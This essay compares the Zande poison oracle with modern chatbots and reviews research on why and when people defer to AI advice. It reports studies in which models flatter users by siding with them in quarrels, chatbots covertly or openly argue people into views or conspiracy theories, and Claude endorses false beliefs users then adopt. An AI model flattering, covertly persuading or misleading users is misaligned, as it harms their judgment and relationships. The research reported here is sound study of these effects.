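4. If the second chicken lived, the neighbour was guilty. If it died too, there was no verdict, and the questioner had to try again another time.

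A verdict requires one chicken to die and the other to live, so the second test rules out a batch of poison that kills every chicken or none. If each chicken dies with probability *p*, regardless of the question, the chance of getting a verdict is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The test prevents an automatic "yes", but it can't make the answer true.

The Pitt Rivers Museum describes the poison oracle as the highest authority in Zande matters. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a study of divination in Cameroon, reports that Azande could appeal a verdict to a higher court, and finally to the king's own oracle, which worked in exactly the same way. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of poison for his household and neighbours, followed its verdicts, and found this as satisfactory a way to run his affairs as any other he knew.

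### How the oracle survived its mistakes

The Azande knew that the oracle sometimes contradicted itself or was wrong. They might explain a failure by saying that someone had gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo before the session, that the poison was too old, or that a witch had interfered. All of these explanations drew on things they already believed, so a failure could even strengthen their belief in witchcraft.

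They were also willing to doubt a particular batch of poison. If it seemed to be killing chickens indiscriminately, they might ask it something absurd, such as whether the questioner would spear the moon that day. If the chicken died, they knew the batch was bad. They doubted individual verdicts and batches, but not that good poison could give true answers.

The Mambila of Cameroon consult spiders, and their diviners also ask only questions with two possible answers. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* finds that when two answers conflict, the diviners take this as a reason to explore a possibility they hadn't considered. The article compares this to an experiment the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published in 1962. Students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to an unseen "counsellor", whose answers were in fact random. The students heard sensible advice in the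 answers, and explained contradictions by supposing, for instance, that the counsellor had since learned more about the problem.

A chatbot's answers are far from random, and many are very good, but Garfinkel's students show how much of an adviser's apparent wisdom can come from the person asking.

### Why an answer without an author is convincing

When somebody tells us something, we usually consider what they might gain if we believed it. Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, call this kind of checking epistemic vigilance and use it to explain why people accept divination, oaths and ordeals as sources of truth. Pascal Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, argues that diviners nearly everywhere make a show of not composing what they say themselves, which he calls "ostensive detachment". The answer seems to come from the cards, the spider or the dying chicken, so listeners have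 less reason to suspect that it serves the diviner's interests.

The Azande ranked their oracles in a way that fits this account. They trusted the poison oracle most, then termites, which answered by eating one of two branches pushed into their mound, and then a wooden rubbing-board that a man worked by hand. They knew that the man could cheat. They told Evans-Pritchard that termites don't listen to the talk in people's homesteads and hear only the question.

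An answer that nobody seems to have written can also help someone avoid blame for a decision. In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer accuses politicians of treating science as diviners treat entrails, to make their own choices look inevitable. A manager who says the AI recommended the redundancies would be doing the same, whether or not she believed the AI was right.

### The prediction from oracles

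This work suggests that people will defer to an AI when its answers seem independent of the person asking, and that affection alone won't give it authority. If so, users would be more willing to follow advice that surprises them than advice that repeats what they already thought. They would also keep consulting a chatbot after catching it in a mistake, and blame the mistake on a badly worded prompt or an outdated model, much as the Azande blamed old poison. These predictions are inferences from Evans-Pritchard's and Boyer's work on divination, and neither writer made them himself.

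The comparison with oracles has limits. Consulting the Zande oracle took poison and chickens, whereas a chatbot's user can ask again for free until she likes the answer. Other people also took a Zande verdict seriously, and Boyer is partly trying to explain why small societies require divination for important collective decisions. A woman who tells her husband that, according to ChatGPT, he is in the wrong will probably not settle their argument, because he knows the answer is based only on her side.

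The most important difference is that the poison oracle's answers came without reasons. A chatbot nearly always gives reasons, so someone who takes its advice may simply have found those reasons good.

### Whether people follow a chatbot's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

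| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| A personal matter, all participants | 75.6% |
| A personal matter, when GPT-4o had details about the participant | 77.7% |
| A personal matter, without those details | 73.6% |
| A very severe personal problem | 62% |
| Hobbies or interests | 59.5% |

These participants had spent 20 minutes with the chatbot, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution. People evidently don't need to be attached to an AI to act on its advice. The participants were also about as likely to follow advice with serious or irreversible consequences as advice with trivial ones.

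Participants who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, as we would expect if people defer to AI as they do to oracles. Similarly, the evangelicals Luhrmann studied tend to credit God with thoughts that don't feel like their own. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, and people may remember advice as surprising because they acted on it.

Following advice is much weaker than deference. Someone who already meant to go to bed earlier can follow a suggestion to do so without giving up her own judgment, and participants' intentions straight after the conversation strongly predicted what they later reported. The hobby group's 59.5 percent suggests that many people will say they followed almost any harmless suggestion. The trial also had no human adviser, so we can't tell whether a friend would have done better than GPT-4o. The advice left people no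 better off in the long run than a chat about hobbies did.

Another experiment comes closer to deference because people acted differently without understanding much more. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. A Zande husband likewise learned what to do from the poison oracle without learning how it produced its answer.

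### Who treats Claude as an authority

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of deference to AI in everyday use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic or the research group ACS, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to believe something false, make moral judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They call this disempowerment potential and distinguish it from deference, which can be reasonable, as when a patient listens to a doctor.

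They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. Two were attachment and "authority projection", which means treating the AI's judgment as superior to one's own. In severe cases, a user might tell Claude that she doesn't know who she is without it, or that she submits to its wisdom completely. The other two were dependence on the AI for daily life and vulnerability, for instance during a mental health crisis.

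Severe disempowerment potential was rare, and its most common kind, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

Some users treated Claude as a kind of oracle, asking it for tarot readings and psychic predictions and accepting the results as guidance. Others asked whether they were wrong in a quarrel or whether a partner loved them, and rarely disputed its answers. That is less surprising given that the researchers had selected conversations in which users handed moral judgments to Claude. A few users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play.

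Attachment was far more common than submission. The researchers analysed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, but only 539 that their classifier flagged for authority projection. If these counts are complete, at most about one in eight of the conversations with attachment at that level also involved authority projection. The true share must be lower, because in some of the 539, users made Claude call *them* master. This supports the claim that affection alone doesn't give an AI authority. But the classifier would miss a user who does whatever her companion suggests without ever saying that it knows best.

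Attachment still seems to matter once someone is relying on the AI. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, users more often showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values when attachment or authority projection was stronger. Of the four conditions, these two had the largest associations with those signs. However, the same model rated the conditions and the outcomes from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could easily have scored high on everything.

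*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a much smaller study of people with AI companions, also found that dependency and deference often went together. One user, unsure about a romantic relationship, asked an AI whether to contact the woman again. Another took her AI companion's advice to talk to other people about her problems, and said this had helped her improve as a person. Deferring to a companion can therefore lead users toward other people as well as away from them.

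### Whether people defer or are simply persuaded

People who change their minds because an AI gave them good evidence haven't deferred to it as the Azande did to the poison oracle. Much of the research on AI persuasion supports the view that AI persuades people through evidence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Their advantage came largely from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it.

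*Just the Facts* (2026) tested more directly what makes AI persuasive, using conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse than the others. An AI that was free to give relevant facts but not told to persuade did about as well as the standard version. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. This last result fits poorly with an explanation based on Boyer's account, because an adviser with an open agenda should lose some of its authority.

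People also seem to notice when an AI's reasons are poor, whereas the Azande did not ask their poison oracle to justify its answers. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants rarely adopted an AI's moral advice if the justification was bad.

Some evidence suggests that an AI's power to persuade doesn't come only from its arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they believed that an AI had no real opinion or that its position was fixed. The Azande likewise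 could argue about whether a batch of oracle poison was good, but it made no sense to try to persuade the poison.

Experiments with written messages have produced conflicting evidence for this advantage. In research by Zakary Tormala and colleagues, people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* But *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling a policy message as coming from AI rather than a human expert made no difference. Tomaino's explanation could account for the second result, since readers can't argue back at a written message, but not the first.

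### Robot preachers and eight weeks of hints

Machines don't gain authority in every role. In 2023, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues reported that people found sermons less credible when a robot or an AI delivered them than when a human did. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, visitors who heard a robot preach also gave less money than those who heard the same sermon from a priest. A current model would write a better sermon than these older machines, but that wouldn't answer what seems to have been the main objection, that a machine can't think or feel as a believer does.

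A preacher and an oracle need different kinds of credibility. A congregation wants someone who holds the faith and lives by it, so a speaker with no beliefs won't be credible to them, but a person consulting an oracle may prefer such a speaker because it has nothing to gain. If this is right, people should accept a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel more readily than its sermon on forgiveness. Jackson's experiments are consistent with this distinction but don't test it.

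The strongest evidence against a general tendency to defer comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

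If regular users gradually absorbed a chatbot's opinions, eight weeks should have had a larger effect. The result is consistent with Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which argues that despite many impressive experiments, there is no evidence of AI changing minds on a large scale outside them.

The study is a weaker test of the prediction from oracles, because the participants never consulted the chatbot about the policy. They were doing other things, and the subject may have come up only now and then. The Azande, by contrast, brought the poison oracle a question they cared about and had agreed beforehand to accept the answer. A closer test would let people ask a chatbot for a verdict on something they were unsure of, and compare the influence of a familiar chatbot with that of an unfamiliar one giving the same reply.

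### Why a chatbot that agrees makes a poor oracle

Users often ask a chatbot for an outside opinion on a quarrel and get their own opinion back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. The study also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

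They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those with the agreeable model were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

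This seems to contradict the prediction from oracles, since people put more trust in the adviser that was less independent of them. But these participants kept their original judgments and held them more firmly, rather than adopting the model's. Such trust shouldn't count as deference unless they would also follow the model when it disagreed with them, which the experiment didn't measure.

Participants may also have mistaken agreement for an independent second opinion. A user could guard against this mistake by borrowing a procedure from the Azande. She would describe the quarrel to the chatbot again in a new conversation, as if she were the other person. If the chatbot sided both times with the person she was speaking as, the Azande would say it had given no verdict. Few people are likely to do this when they like the first answer.

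Flattery seems to attract people more by making them feel close to the AI than by making it seem wise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Participants normally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but the flattering AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of this change, but greater certainty did not account for it.

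A user may turn first to a companion that always agrees with her, but it may have little power to change her mind. It can still do harm, as when it made people less willing to apologise. A companion that usually agrees but occasionally objects could have more influence than either a flatterer or a critic, because users would see its rare objections as meaningful. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed treasured the first time a companion "called out" their behaviour, which hints at this effect, but none of the experiments covered here tested it.

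### Whether deference survives mistakes

The Azande kept consulting their oracle despite its errors, but people sometimes stop relying on machines that make mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of this aversion to algorithms in their trial, but their participants hadn't just watched GPT-4o get something wrong.

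In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting an AI's claims. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants argued into believing the theory reported more trust in AI than those argued out of it. But when they later received a correction, the effect on their beliefs disappeared.

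People can therefore give up a false answer once they learn that it is false. But the Azande also rejected bad verdicts and never stopped consulting oracles, so the test of whether people defer to AI in the same way is whether they bring their next serious question to the same AI after a correction.

Conversations with Claude include examples of both reactions. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 conversations in which users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it, and some complained that Claude had made them do stupid things. Some wished they had listened to their own intuition, which suggests they had stopped deferring to Claude, although they were still telling it about their regret. In another group of about 50, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them continued to hold those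 beliefs.

Companion users explain away at least some failures. Those interviewed by Lee and colleagues excused a companion's out-of-character behaviour by drawing on what they had learned about the technology. Blaming a new safety filter is much like blaming a witch for spoiling an oracle's poison, although the filter often is the cause. But these users were protecting a relationship, and not necessarily a source of advice. Someone can forgive a companion for bad career advice and still ask a colleague next time.

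### Attachment, deference and distress

If attached users turn out to defer more, there are at least three possible reasons. Attachment could cause deference, because people give more weight to advice from someone they love. The effect could also run the other way, because a person who brings every problem to the same adviser comes to feel close to it. Or something else, such as distress, could make people seek both comfort and instructions.

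Attachment may cause deference. The Claude conversations are compatible with this, but they can't show which came first, because the researchers saw each conversation separately. Luettgau's trial shows that people can follow advice without being attached, though attachment may still make them more likely to do so. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models made people keener on AI companionship in future, but this doesn't show that people would accept those models' judgments. Their method could test this by having a warm and a cold model give the same unwelcome advice after a month of conversation.

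Deferring to an AI may cause people to grow attached to it, but nobody seems to have tested this by randomly assigning people to follow an AI's advice and then measuring how close they felt to it. Several people in Lee and colleagues' study first opened a chatbot for practical help and only later fell in love with it. In the Claude conversations with strong attachment, users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, who offers both guidance and care. Both findings suggest that advice can lead to a bond. But asking for help with a job application isn't deference, and people may grow attached because they feel listened to, whether or not they follow the advice.

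**Distress may cause both.** Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations, making it the most common of the four conditions at that level. Disempowerment potential rose steadily with vulnerability, which makes distress a strong candidate. Yet in Luettgau's trial, people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, and those with moderately serious problems were the most likely. Perhaps people in real trouble find it harder to act on any advice, or doubt that 20 minutes with a chatbot can be enough. The trial also gave volunteers only a single conversation, so it is a poor guide to how someone who has been writing to Claude all night would respond.

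The data come closest to supporting a common cause of deference and attachment, with better evidence for flattery than for distress as that cause. Cheng and colleagues varied flattery at random and found that it increased both trust in the model and the wish to use it again. These are only parts of deference and attachment, respectively. Still, a company that makes its chatbot more agreeable could increase both at once, and a survey would then find that the most attached users were also the most trusting, even if neither feeling had caused the other.
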